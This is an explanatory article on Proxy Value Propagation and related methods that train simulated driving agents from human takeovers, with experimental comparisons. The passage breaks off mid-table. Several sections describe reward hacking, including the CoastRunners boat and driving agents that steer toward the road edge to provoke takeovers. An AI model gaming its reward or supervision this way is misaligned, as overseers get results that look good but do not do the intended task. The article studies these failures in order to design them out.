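# Proxy Value Propagation: training a driving agent from human takeovers

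## Why train a driving agent from human takeovers

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) trains a computer program to drive without giving it a numerical score for good driving. A person watches the program drive a simulated car, takes over when it errs and then hands back control, and the algorithm learns a driving policy from those takeovers. Peng, Mo and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 and describe it in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025). It grew out of dissatisfaction with two older methods, which reward a program for good driving or show it recordings of good drivers.

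### States, actions and values

When a learner's car drifts right, towards a vehicle parked at the kerb, the *state* is the information that the driving program, or *agent*, receives at that instant. In MetaDrive, the simulator used in many of the experiments, the state includes the car's speed, heading and steering angle, its distance from the road's edges, the direction of the route and 240 distance readings of the surroundings. The *action* is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, and the policy still in training is the *novice policy*.

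In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a *reward* after each step, a number that rates what just happened. Training aims at the largest total reward over the whole drive, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. To choose well now, the agent needs an estimate of what each action will bring later. That estimate is the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The ordinary Q-learning update is:

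Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose holding course hits the parked vehicle, which gives a reward of −5 and ends the drive, while steering left gives no immediate reward but leads to a state whose best action already has a Q-value of 9. With γ at 0.99, the value of holding course moves towards −5 and the value of steering left moves towards 8.91. This method is called *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. It updates an action's value using the reward and the value of the next state, so over many updates the outcome of a drive changes the values of the earlier actions that led to it.

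The algorithm keeps its past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it, so it can use one encounter with the parked vehicle in many updates. The stored actions don't have to come from the current policy, so a human could have supplied them.

### Faulty rewards, crashes and missing states

Someone has to write a driving agent's reward and decide how much everything counts. Peng, Mo and colleagues describe MetaDrive's reward as giving one point per metre of progress, up to 0.1 points per step for speed and 10 points for arriving, and subtracting 5 points for a collision and 5 for leaving the road. With those weights, five metres of progress offset a collision, and it is hard to justify choosing five metres rather than five hundred.

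*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as an agent exploiting a loophole in its reward instead of doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a boat in 2016 using points in the racing game CoastRunners as its reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it outscored human players by 20 percent on average.

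Driving rewards have comparable flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications, ten of them in detail. For nine, they could compare the total reward for a drive that goes well until a crash halfway to the destination with the total reward for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive with the crash a higher total. They also calculated how many crashes per kilometre a car could have before staying parked earned more reward. For all nine, this rate was higher than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison hardly applies.

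Knox and colleagues saw nothing as blatant as the circling boat in published driving work. They attribute this to designers catching such failures before publication, since all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar adjustments. A large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. With a smaller one, the cars learned to change lanes but then got stuck changing lanes endlessly, until the researchers added a reward for keeping to the rightmost lane. By contrast, when a reward only penalises collisions, the best policy is often to stand still, according to the comparison of reward designs in *DriveMind* (2025).

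Even with a perfect reward, exploration would still be a problem, because an agent that learns by trial and error learns about crashes by having them. In the example above, the value of holding course fell to −5 because the car hit the parked vehicle and was penalized. Peng, Mo and colleagues report crash counts that would be tolerable only in a simulator. Over a million training steps in MetaDrive, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms had roughly 1,700 crashes (TD3), 2,800 (SAC) and 24,000 (PPO). A variant of SAC with an explicit constraint on crashes still had about 1,800.

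The obvious alternative is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to reproduce a good driver's recorded action in each state. The policy causes no crashes during training. But good drivers do not drift towards parked vehicles, so the recordings contain no example of what to do half a metre from one. A small steering error takes the cloned policy into a state for which it has no data, where it errs again, usually by more. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe this problem, usually called *covariate shift*, in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*.

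How badly cloning fails depends on the recordings. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) tested cloning on an hour of skilled human driving, about 36,000 steps. The *success rate*, the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its destination driving alone, was 0.01. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used 250,000 steps from an already trained driving program and reported a success rate of 0.57, though the car averaged only 15 km/h. More data evidently helps, but a person would have to drive for about seven hours to record 250,000 steps at the same rate as in the human recordings.

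### Passive and active involvement

Since the missing states are the ones the learner gets itself into, it makes sense to let the learner drive and have an expert supply the right action wherever it ends up. DAgger, published by Stéphane Ross and colleagues in 2011, does this. It works well when the expert is a program, but people find it awkward. At every step of a training run, DAgger chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether to send the car the expert's action or the novice's. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue that a person whose steering takes effect only some of the time perceives a lag and starts to drive differently, which spoils the data. Labelling the actions afterwards is no better. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that half a minute of robot operation at 20 actions a second needs 600 labels, each a guess at what the person would have done.

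Peng, Mo and colleagues sort methods of involving a person in training by whether that person can step in. With *passive involvement*, the person ranks trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour) afterwards, or supplies an action when the agent requests one. Neither helps the drifting car much, because a ranking arrives after the collision and a request depends on the agent detecting that it is in trouble. Human judgement at a distance can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people compared video clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects, and the hand learned to hover in front of the object, where it looked from the camera's angle as if it had a grip.

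With *active involvement*, a person called the *supervisor* watches the agent throughout and may take control at any moment. A *takeover* begins when the supervisor presses a button to override the agent and ends when they release it. If the supervisor steers a drifting car away from a parked vehicle, they prevent a collision, and the algorithm learns both that the agent's action was wrong in that state and what a better action looks like. When the supervisor doesn't intervene, that is weak evidence that the agent's driving was acceptable. Active involvement requires constant attention from someone who can do the task. Ranking doesn't, so it suits tasks that no human could demonstrate, such as setting the torque at every joint of a six-legged robot.

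### From imitating corrections to HACO

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, is the simplest way to use takeovers. The supervisor takes the wheel when the car enters a dangerous state, drives it back to safety without interruption and then returns control. The algorithm adds only those recovery steps to its data and trains the policy to imitate them. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a task much like the running example, a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. They started with a policy cloned from 10,000 steps of human driving and refined it over five rounds of up to 2,000 further steps each. On a real car facing simulated obstacles, the refined policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Because the test was so small, they treat the result only as a hint.

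HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did on its own. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues designed for robot arms, keeps those steps but draws equal numbers of human and agent steps into each training batch, so that a few corrections count as much as many routine steps. In a simulated task of threading a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded 87 percent of the time, against 75 percent for HG-DAgger. Keeping the agent's steps without the equal weighting also gave 75 percent, so the benefit came from the weighting.

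HG-DAgger and IWR are both still imitation methods, so they can't use the human's rejection of an action. HG-DAgger leaves the agent's drift towards the parked vehicle out of its data, and IWR includes the steps leading up to the takeover as actions to copy. Both methods also treat each step separately, without accounting for where it leads. With Q-values, a rejected action can have a low value, and TD learning links each action to its consequences.

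Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the 2021 method of Peng, Li and colleagues, used a program as the instructor. This supervisor was a policy already trained with PPO, and it took over whenever it gave the agent's action too low a probability. In those steps, the algorithm raised the Q-value of the supervisor's action and lowered that of the agent's, alongside ordinary TD learning from rewards. In a control experiment that mattered for later work, setting the reward to zero throughout reduced the success rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

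Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou published the next year, accordingly dropped the reward and put a person in the supervisor's place. It is *reward-free*: the simulator's scores serve only to test the finished driver. The policy maximises the expected value of three terms:

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is a *proxy value*, a Q-value built from takeovers rather than rewards. At each takeover, the algorithm raises the value of the human's action relative to that of the action the human overrode. TD learning without a reward term then propagates these values to other steps. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and including it keeps the agent exploring within the limits the supervisor sets. Q_int is the discounted total of future takeover costs, and subtracting it trains the agent to need less help.

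The cost of a takeover depends on how far the two drivers disagreed. If a_n is the novice's action and a_h the human's, it is:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each drawn as an arrow with a steering part and a throttle part. If the agent accelerates straight ahead and the supervisor brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the supervisor keeps the same throttle and adds an equal amount of steering, the arrows are 45 degrees apart and the cost is about 0.3. The cost depends only on direction, so it is the same for a touch on the brake and an emergency stop. HACO applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover, because that is the action the person objected to. Varying the cost with the angle allows for slow reactions. By the time the supervisor grabs the wheel, the agent may already be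 correcting itself, and a fixed cost would punish the correction. When Li, Peng and Zhou tried a fixed cost of 1, the trained car did not move from its starting point.

With the penalty removed altogether, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, and its success rate in testing was 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the full method. The human's actions during a takeover have high proxy values, and TD learning passes those values back to whatever led to the takeover. Heading for the road's edge or a parked vehicle therefore gets a high value when a human is there to take over. In testing no human takes over, so the car leaves the road.

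Li, Peng and Zhou ran that experiment once, with one human subject, which would be weak evidence by itself. But Peng, Li and colleagues had already seen the same behavior in EGPO, with a program as supervisor and five repetitions. Without a limit on takeovers, the agent drove toward the road boundary and never reached its destination in testing. The incentive evidently comes from learning values from takeovers, whether a human or a program takes over.

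HACO worked, then, but its makers were not satisfied with it. On the project page for PVP, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) list jittery, oscillating driving, forgetting, and trouble with actions that are rare but necessary. The jitter made the car tiring to supervise. HACO's policy draws each action at random from a distribution, so the steering wavers from step to step, and people found it hard to react when the car suddenly swerved towards the side of the road. HACO also sets no upper limit on its proxy values, so a supervisor who pushes a gamepad stick all the way over teaches the agent ever more extreme steering. (PVP fixes its labels at +1 and −1.)

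The forgetting comes from the replay buffer. HACO stores human and agent steps together and samples them uniformly, so as the agent improves and takeovers become less frequent, the agent's steps far outnumber the human's. Short manoeuvres are affected most because they leave few records in the buffer. Pulling away from a standstill, for example, takes only a moment at the start of each episode, and Peng, Mo and colleagues describe policies that sometimes failed to do it even after the supervisor had shown them how several times.

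## Supervising a training session

Before training starts, the supervisor learns to drive the simulated car. Peng and colleagues recruited five college students aged 20 to 30, all with a driving licence and some experience of video games. Each student practised with the steering wheel, gamepad and keyboard until they had completed at least ten successful episodes (attempts to reach a destination).

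The session then begins with an agent that has never driven. Peng and colleagues advise the supervisor to keep full control for the first one or two episodes, which gives the algorithm some competent driving to start from. After that, the supervisor lets the agent drive and takes over whenever the car seems to be in danger, breaks a traffic rule or drives in a way the supervisor wouldn't. This last condition includes driving that is safe and legal. For example, if the car stays behind a slow lorry, a supervisor who would overtake can take over and do so.

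According to the instructions published with the code on GitHub, a keyboard user takes over by pressing the space bar or any driving key. Wheel users take over with the gear shifters, and gamepad users with the buttons and triggers. A full run in MetaDrive lasts 40,000 steps, or about 67 minutes at ten steps a second. The algorithm updates the policy once after every step, so it makes 30 updates during a three-second takeover.

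metadriverse also advises people to demonstrate consistently. The advice comes from a troubleshooting note on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles in which the agent has to find a door. The demonstrator there always walked round the room counterclockwise. The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven squares and has no memory, so if the person turns left on one occasion and right on another with the same view, nothing in the agent's input accounts for the difference. The driving instructions don't repeat this, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose a supervisor passes parked vehicles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, overriding the agent each time. PVP may then label the same steering +1 in one takeover and −1 in another, and the value that best fits both labels is 0.

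### What the session records

While the agent drives, the algorithm stores each step in the *novice buffer* as (s, a_n, s′), where s is the state, a_n is the agent's action and s′ is the next state. During a takeover, the agent still proposes actions, but the simulator ignores them. The *human buffer* stores these steps as (s, a_n, a_h, s′), where a_h is the human's action and s′ is the state that results from it. If the supervisor steers away from a parked vehicle, the buffer therefore contains the action the agent proposed but not the collision it would have caused.

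The two drivers together produce a mixed behaviour policy, π_b:

π_b(a|s) = (1 − I(s, μ_n(s))) δ(a − μ_n(s)) + I(s, μ_n(s)) π_h(a|s)

Here μ_n(s) is the action the novice policy chooses, and δ puts all the probability on a single action. π_h is the human supervisor's way of driving, which can vary. The indicator I is 1 when the supervisor overrides the novice, in which case the car takes the supervisor's action, and 0 when the car takes the novice's.

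Treating a takeover as a response to the action the agent is about to take is a simplification. Supervisors can see that action only in MiniGrid, where the program displays each move for the person to approve. Driving is too fast for this, so the supervisor reacts to the car's motion, which results from actions already taken. If the supervisor needs half a second to react, five more steps pass before the takeover.

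### How many crashes supervision prevents

Peng and colleagues count one crash for every training time step in which the car is touching a vehicle, an obstacle or the pavement, so a long scrape counts several times. The last column below shows their totals divided by the length of each run.

| Training run | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 |
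| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 |
| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 |
| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 76.8 | 1.9 |
| PVP, gamepad | 40,000 | 21 | 0.5 |
| PVP, wheel | 40,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 |
| Human driving throughout | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 |

With a keyboard, PVP had about 317 times fewer crashes than PPO, because the run was 25 times shorter and the crash rate was about 13 times lower. PVP had 23 times fewer crashes than TD3, but only because its run was shorter. The supervised car crashed slightly more often per step. The shorter run is still a benefit, and in the gamepad experiment TD3 hadn't matched after 300,000 steps what PVP achieved in 37,000. But this benefit comes from learning faster, and a supervisor who catches errors in time ought to lower the crash rate as well. TD3's average crash rate may be misleadingly low, because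 it covers a million steps and the agent had learned something by the time it drove most of them. A comparison with TD3's first 40,000 steps would be better, but it can't be made from the totals.

The low rates for HG-DAgger and IWR also need careful interpretation. In the HACO experiments, Li and colleagues found that 10,000 or 20,000 steps of recorded human driving were not enough for these methods to learn basic skills, so they started both from a policy cloned on 30,000 steps. The step counts in the table appear to include those recordings, since humans drove more than three quarters of the steps in both runs. PVP started without a pretrained policy, and humans drove 37 percent of the steps in its keyboard run.

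The device made more difference than the choice between PVP and either imitation method. HACO shows the same pattern, with 42 crashes on the wheel, 55 on the gamepad and 130 on the keyboard. One likely reason is that each key press changes the steering by a fixed increment, so a sharp swerve takes several steps. These are mostly single runs, though, and the wheel session even had a lower crash rate than the person who drove throughout.

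None of these rates would be acceptable on a road, though the test scenes have heavy traffic and many obstacles. The supervised car collided about once every 52 seconds on average when the supervisor used the keyboard, and about once every five and a half minutes when the supervisor used the wheel.

### A bound on unwanted actions

Peng and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often the car does something the supervisor doesn't want during training. Let C(s, a) be 1 if action a in state s goes against the supervisor's intentions and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm never sees C. The limit applies to the expected number of unwanted actions, with later ones discounted:

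S = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An unwanted action can come from either driver. Sometimes the agent chooses one and the supervisor lets it through, and the share of all steps in which this happens is the missed-takeover rate, κ. At other times the supervisor is driving and makes a mistake. If the supervisor drives a share ψ of the steps (the intervention rate) and errs in a share ε of those, such mistakes make up a share εψ of the total. The chance of an unwanted action at any step is then at most κ + εψ. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the limit is:

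S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

If the missed-takeover rate is 0.01 and the human error rate is 0.02 (both illustrative values), the keyboard intervention rate of 0.37 and discount factor of 0.99 from the experiments give a limit of (0.01 + 0.0074) / 0.01 = 1.74, on a scale where 100 would mean that every action was unwanted. Raising the missed-takeover rate to 0.05 raises the limit to 5.74. Raising the human error rate by the same amount instead, to 0.06, raises it only to 3.22. By this measure, a supervisor's attention matters more than their driving skill, and the gap widens as the agent improves and the intervention rate falls.

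Peng and colleagues define both error rates as averages over the states a human driver would visit. The mixed policy visits other states, such as half a metre from a parked vehicle, and the proof uses the error rates there too. The proof therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the missed-takeover rate holds on average over the states the mixed policy reaches.

The human error rate has to meet a stricter condition. It must hold in every state, because takeovers cluster in difficult places. If it held only on average over the states the mixed policy visits, all the errors might occur during takeovers. The factor ψ would then drop out, and the limit in the first example would be 3.0 instead of 1.74. Li and colleagues assumed error rates that hold in every state when they proved a similar bound for HACO.

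Some evidence suggests that people do worse during takeovers. *Q-OIL* (2026) scores human actions by their estimated value relative to an expert's action in the same state. Over about 40,000 takeover steps, the human corrections fell further short of the expert than ordinary human demonstrations did. A supervisor who errs in 10 percent of takeover steps instead of 2 percent would raise the limit in the first example to 4.7.

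The bound also doesn't measure how well the agent drives alone. If a supervisor with the same 2 percent error rate drove the whole session, the missed-takeover rate would be 0, the intervention rate 1 and the limit 2.0, however bad the agent was. The proof doesn't use PVP's learning rule, so the result would also hold for an agent that learned nothing.

### How the supervisors rated it

The five students also rated four methods from 1 to 5. *Compliance* is how well the agent did what they intended, and *performance* is how fast it learned and how well it drove. A higher *stress* score means the supervisor was more relaxed.

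| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

PVP came first on every question. Its large lead over HACO on stress fits the complaints about HACO's jittery steering, because PVP's deterministic policy always steers the same way in the same state. Its lead over IWR on stress is only 0.2 points, which is not a real difference with five students whose scores varied by 0.5 or 0.6 points.

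Peng and colleagues randomised the order of devices, tasks and algorithms for each student, so that practice wouldn't favour whichever method came last. The questionnaire is less neutral, because its examples draw attention to faults that PVP's deterministic policy and balanced sampling are meant to remove. Its examples of bad performance are an agent that forgets what it has learned and one that never learns to accelerate, and its examples of stress include oscillation and having to teach things again. The students were also young and used to video games, and no session lasted more than an hour. We can infer little from their scores about how an older driver would feel, or how anyone would feel after a full day of supervising.

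### When supervisors are late or make mistakes

PVP assumes that the supervisor watches the whole session and always demonstrates the right action. Peng and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. They suggest adding a cost function to the training environment to penalise bad demonstrations, but this would mean writing part of a reward by hand, which PVP otherwise avoids.

Lapses of attention are hard to avoid. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that their human expert often took over late without being told to. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also point out that as an agent improves, people trust it more and may watch it less closely.

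The agent also learns less from late takeovers. If the expert takes control just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a method based on HG-DAgger, but PVP is vulnerable to the same problem because it stores the drift before a late takeover in the novice buffer, along with all the driving that the supervisor had no objection to. To correct for late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each one was, and use the answers to estimate which earlier actions were at fault.

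Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to make late takeovers less likely. Their method, PPL, forecasts the car's path over the next ten steps if the agent keeps repeating its current action. The supervisor's screen shows this path as dots, which are green if the path is clear and red if it leads to a collision. The display updates once a second, so the supervisor can take over before the car is in danger.

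An early takeover creates a problem of its own, because the car then never reaches the dangerous states and the human never demonstrates what to do in them. PPL fills the gap by applying each correction to the first four predicted states as well as the current one. For each predicted state s̃, it trains the policy to prefer the human's action to the agent's by minimising:

−log σ( β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃) )

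The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss shrinks as the human's action becomes more probable than the agent's. PPL adds ordinary imitation of the human's steps and uses no Q-values. In MetaDrive, copying the correction to four states worked best. The human chose the correction for the current state, so the further ahead PPL copies it, the less likely it is to match what they would do there.

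After 10,000 steps with human supervisors, a quarter of a normal PVP run, PPL had a success rate of 0.76 and PVP 0.46. Humans drove 2,900 of those steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. The display can't account for all of PPL's gain, because PPL also did better when Cai and colleagues replaced the humans with a trained driving program. The program used the same takeover rule for every method, based on the forecast path. In that test, PPL reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 0.56 after 10,000.

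The forecast can also be crude. A simple model of the car's motion, which assumes that all other traffic stands still, did almost as well as running the simulator ahead. But someone still has to watch the screen, and PPL still assumes that every correction is the best possible one. Since it copies each correction to several states, it presumably spreads the bad ones too.

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, ICLR 2025) presents AGSA, a method that relieves the supervisor of constant watching. A second program, the *gating agent*, decides when the human should drive. When it requests help, the person drives for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. These answers train the gating agent. The driving agent receives a reward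 of −1 for the action just before each request and 0 for its other actions. It never imitates the human, so clumsy driving can't teach it bad habits directly.

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students who knew little or nothing about the simulator, and made their task harder with random control delays and changes of speed. After 20,000 steps, AGSA had a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.17 for PVP. There were 51 safety violations during training with AGSA and 64 with PVP, including leaving the road. Xue and colleagues reasonably count watching as work, so PVP occupied the human for all 20,000 steps, compared with 7,900 for AGSA. Participants rated PVP's performance at 3.2 out of 5, below the 4.8 in its own user study, and said it needed more concentration than AGSA (4.5 compared with 1.6).

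A success rate of 0.40 is still poor, but the experiment shows how much PVP depends on a skilled person with responsive controls. A weakness of AGSA is that no human is watching when the gating agent fails to request help. In this test, it still had fewer safety violations than PVP did under constant but delayed supervision.

Work on robot arms automates the correction as well as the decision to intervene. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the robot's progress from camera images. If progress stalls over several steps, the system looks up a similar failure in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards a good state that followed. On five tasks with a real arm, humans controlled 14.6 percent of training steps, compared with 34.3 percent for HIL-SERL, an existing system that relies on human takeovers. Average success rose from 81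 to 88 percent, but with 20 test episodes per task, that is a difference of seven episodes in 100. UniIntervene also uses a task reward, which PVP avoids. Because it intervenes when progress stalls, it could miss a car drifting towards a parked vehicle, which keeps making progress until the collision.

Before the main training begins, UniIntervene learns when to intervene, so what it learned can go out of date as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) continues this learning during training. Its program chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path and a controller that follows a structured plan for the task. At intervals the program runs the learning policy unassisted to test it. Humans controlled 0.77 percent of the steps, and average success was 89.67 percent, 6 points above the best alternative.

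However, automatic and human help together still took up 56 percent of training steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the task-plan controller. Much of the supervisor's work has therefore passed to whoever builds that controller. A person can also still take over for safety, and the 0.77 percent figure excludes any time they spend watching in case they need to step in.

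## Turning takeovers into a driving policy

PVP learns from the human and novice buffers while the session is running. In the driving tasks, it trains two neural networks: a *value network*, which estimates the Q-value of an action in a given state, and a *policy network*, which chooses the action.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the value network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its estimates are from their targets. PVP adds two losses together. The label loss covers the human buffer:

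J_PV = E[ (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² ]

E is the average over the sampled steps, and a_h and a_n are the human's and the agent's actions. The loss is smallest when the human's action has value +1 and the agent's has value −1.

The label loss leaves out every state in which the agent was driving. The TD loss connects those states to the labelled ones. It is ordinary Q-learning with the reward removed, and it covers both buffers:

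J_TD = E[ (Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′))² ]

Here a is the action the car actually took. Q̂ is the *target network*, a copy of the value network that changes more slowly, so that the target doesn't jump with every update. The TD loss alone would teach the agent nothing, since a network that gives every action a value of 0 already satisfies it. The agent learns which driving is good or bad only from the labels.

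PVP could instead have imitated the steps the supervisor let pass. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adds an imitation term for the human's steps but still uses TD learning for the agent's. It explains that the agent's unchallenged actions are unreliable, and that copying them step by step could compound their errors. TD learning can still use these steps because it needs only an accurate record of what each action leads to, which even a clumsy step provides.

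How the agent then chooses an action depends on the task. In driving, steering and throttle vary continuously, so the algorithm can't compare every option. PVP therefore builds on TD3, which trains the policy network μ to output actions with high Q-values by minimising −E[Q(s, μ(s))]. MiniGrid has only a few possible moves, so PVP builds on DQN, which has no policy network and picks the move with the highest Q-value. DQN normally makes some random moves to explore, but PVP removes them.

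In the driving tasks, one training step runs as follows:

1. The policy network proposes an action. The car takes it, unless the supervisor is driving.
2. The algorithm stores the step in the novice buffer or the human buffer.
3. It draws equal numbers of past steps from the two buffers.
4. It adjusts the value network to reduce the sum of the two losses.
5. It adjusts the policy network towards actions with higher Q-values and moves the target network 0.5 percent of the way towards the value network.

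All the tasks use a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.0001, but the other main settings vary. In CARLA, a second driving simulator, the agent receives a bird's-eye image of the road.

| | MetaDrive | CARLA | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | TD3 | TD3 | DQN |
| Steps in each training batch | 100 | 128 | 256 |
| Steps before learning starts | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Updates per step | 1 | 1 | 32 |

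PVP therefore starts learning after ten seconds of driving, when the supervisor is normally still at the wheel. Peng and colleagues' plain TD3 baseline started learning after 10,000 steps.

### A takeover in numbers

Suppose the car drifts right towards a parked vehicle. The supervisor takes over and steers left, while the agent still proposes steering right. The label loss moves the value of steering left in that state towards +1 and the value of steering right towards −1. The policy network then learns to steer left there.

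TD learning passes these values back to earlier steps, multiplying them by 0.99 at each step. If no other label interferes, a +1 label is worth about 0.90 ten steps earlier (one second) and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier (ten seconds). A takeover thus strongly affects the value of the second or two before it and weakly affects that of the rest of the drive.

The labels conflict when the agent proposes exactly what the human does. The label loss then pulls that action's value towards both +1 and −1, and the best compromise is 0. This can easily happen in MiniGrid, where there are only a few moves to choose from. Steering angles rarely match exactly, but they can be close, and then the network has to fit opposite values to almost identical actions.

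PVP also labels every action the agent proposes during a takeover, though the supervisor never sees these proposals in the driving tasks. A three-second takeover produces 30 labels of −1, even if the agent would have driven acceptably after the first half-second. HACO, by contrast, applies its takeover cost only at the first step of a takeover.

### Could the agent learn to seek takeovers?

HACO's agent learned to provoke takeovers when Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost. PVP has no such cost, so it could have the same problem. This is an inference from Peng and colleagues' formulas; they don't analyse the possibility for PVP's labels.

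The agent's last step before the supervisor takes over has no label, because the supervisor hasn't intervened yet. Its TD target is 0.99 times the value of the best action in the next state, where the human's action has a value of +1. If the human's action is the one that gives the maximum in the formula, the target is +0.99, and the drift towards the parked vehicle gets almost the highest value possible. Staying in lane might lead to a +1 label only a hundred steps later, which would give it a value of 0.37.

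DQN finds the maximum by comparing every action, but TD3 doesn't search for it. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* says that standard TD3 takes the action a slowly updated copy of the policy would choose, adds a little random noise, and uses the lower of two value networks' estimates. If PVP keeps this rule, the value of the drift changes during training. At first the policy still proposes the rejected action in the takeover state, so the drift's target is about −0.99. Once the policy has learned to steer away from the parked vehicle, the target rises towards +0.99.

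The noise blurs the difference between the labels. Its default standard deviation is 0.2 in Stable-Baselines3, the library on which Peng and colleagues built most of their code, and steering ranges from −1 to 1. If the human's steering and the agent's differ by less than 0.2, the target mixes the two labels and ends up nearer to 0.

So the incentive can exist, but several things weaken it. The supervisor drives the first episodes, so ordinary lane-keeping gets +1 labels too. Values also stay close to the range from −1 to +1, so a takeover can't become worth many times more than normal driving. If the supervisor takes over as soon as the drift begins, the drift becomes the rejected action and gets −1. Late takeovers leave the drift unlabelled, which is another reason they are harmful.

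In practice the incentive can't have been dominant, since PVP's agent needed less help as training went on and had a success rate of 0.857 in MetaDrive when it drove alone. Adding a takeover cost to PVP would show whether any of the incentive remains, but Peng and colleagues didn't test this.

A similar problem occurs in robot training that uses rewards. When a human rescues a failing attempt and the robot then succeeds, TD learning passes credit for the success back to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) detect where the task was going backwards before a takeover and lower the TD targets for those steps. Over five tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose from 58 percent with HIL-SERL to 82.5 percent with their method, and the share of steps controlled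 by a human fell from 47 to 32 percent. Some of this gain may come from also training the policy directly towards the human's correction and away from the rejected action.

Their correction to the targets wouldn't help PVP much. Its size is how much higher the value network scores the rejected action than the human's, and PVP's labels already reverse that ordering. A rule from *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) would fit better. When a human has intervened, the rule uses the final success or failure to judge only the steps the robot takes on its own after the last takeover. The equivalent in PVP would be to stop TD learning from passing values back across the moment of takeover.

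### Why PVP doesn't use rewards of +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning fails with a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each action the human overrides. TD learning requires the state that an action led to, but the car never carried out the overridden action, so there is no next state to learn from. Observing one would mean letting the car continue towards the parked vehicle. The label loss avoids this problem by setting the action's value directly.

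That leaves only the +1 rewards, which the agent can collect by driving badly enough to keep the human at the wheel. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful no matter how much the human helped.

Rewards also add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a three-second takeover would bring a total reward of about 26, and an endless one would bring 100. PVP's label loss instead sets the target value of the human's action at +1, however long the takeover lasts.

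A negative reward can work if it goes to a different step. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives −1 to the agent's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. The car did carry out that last action, so its next state is known. The agent then gets the highest total reward by avoiding takeovers.

| | Agent's last step before the takeover | Agent's overridden proposal | Human's action |
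|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewards | 0 | −1, but unusable | +1 |
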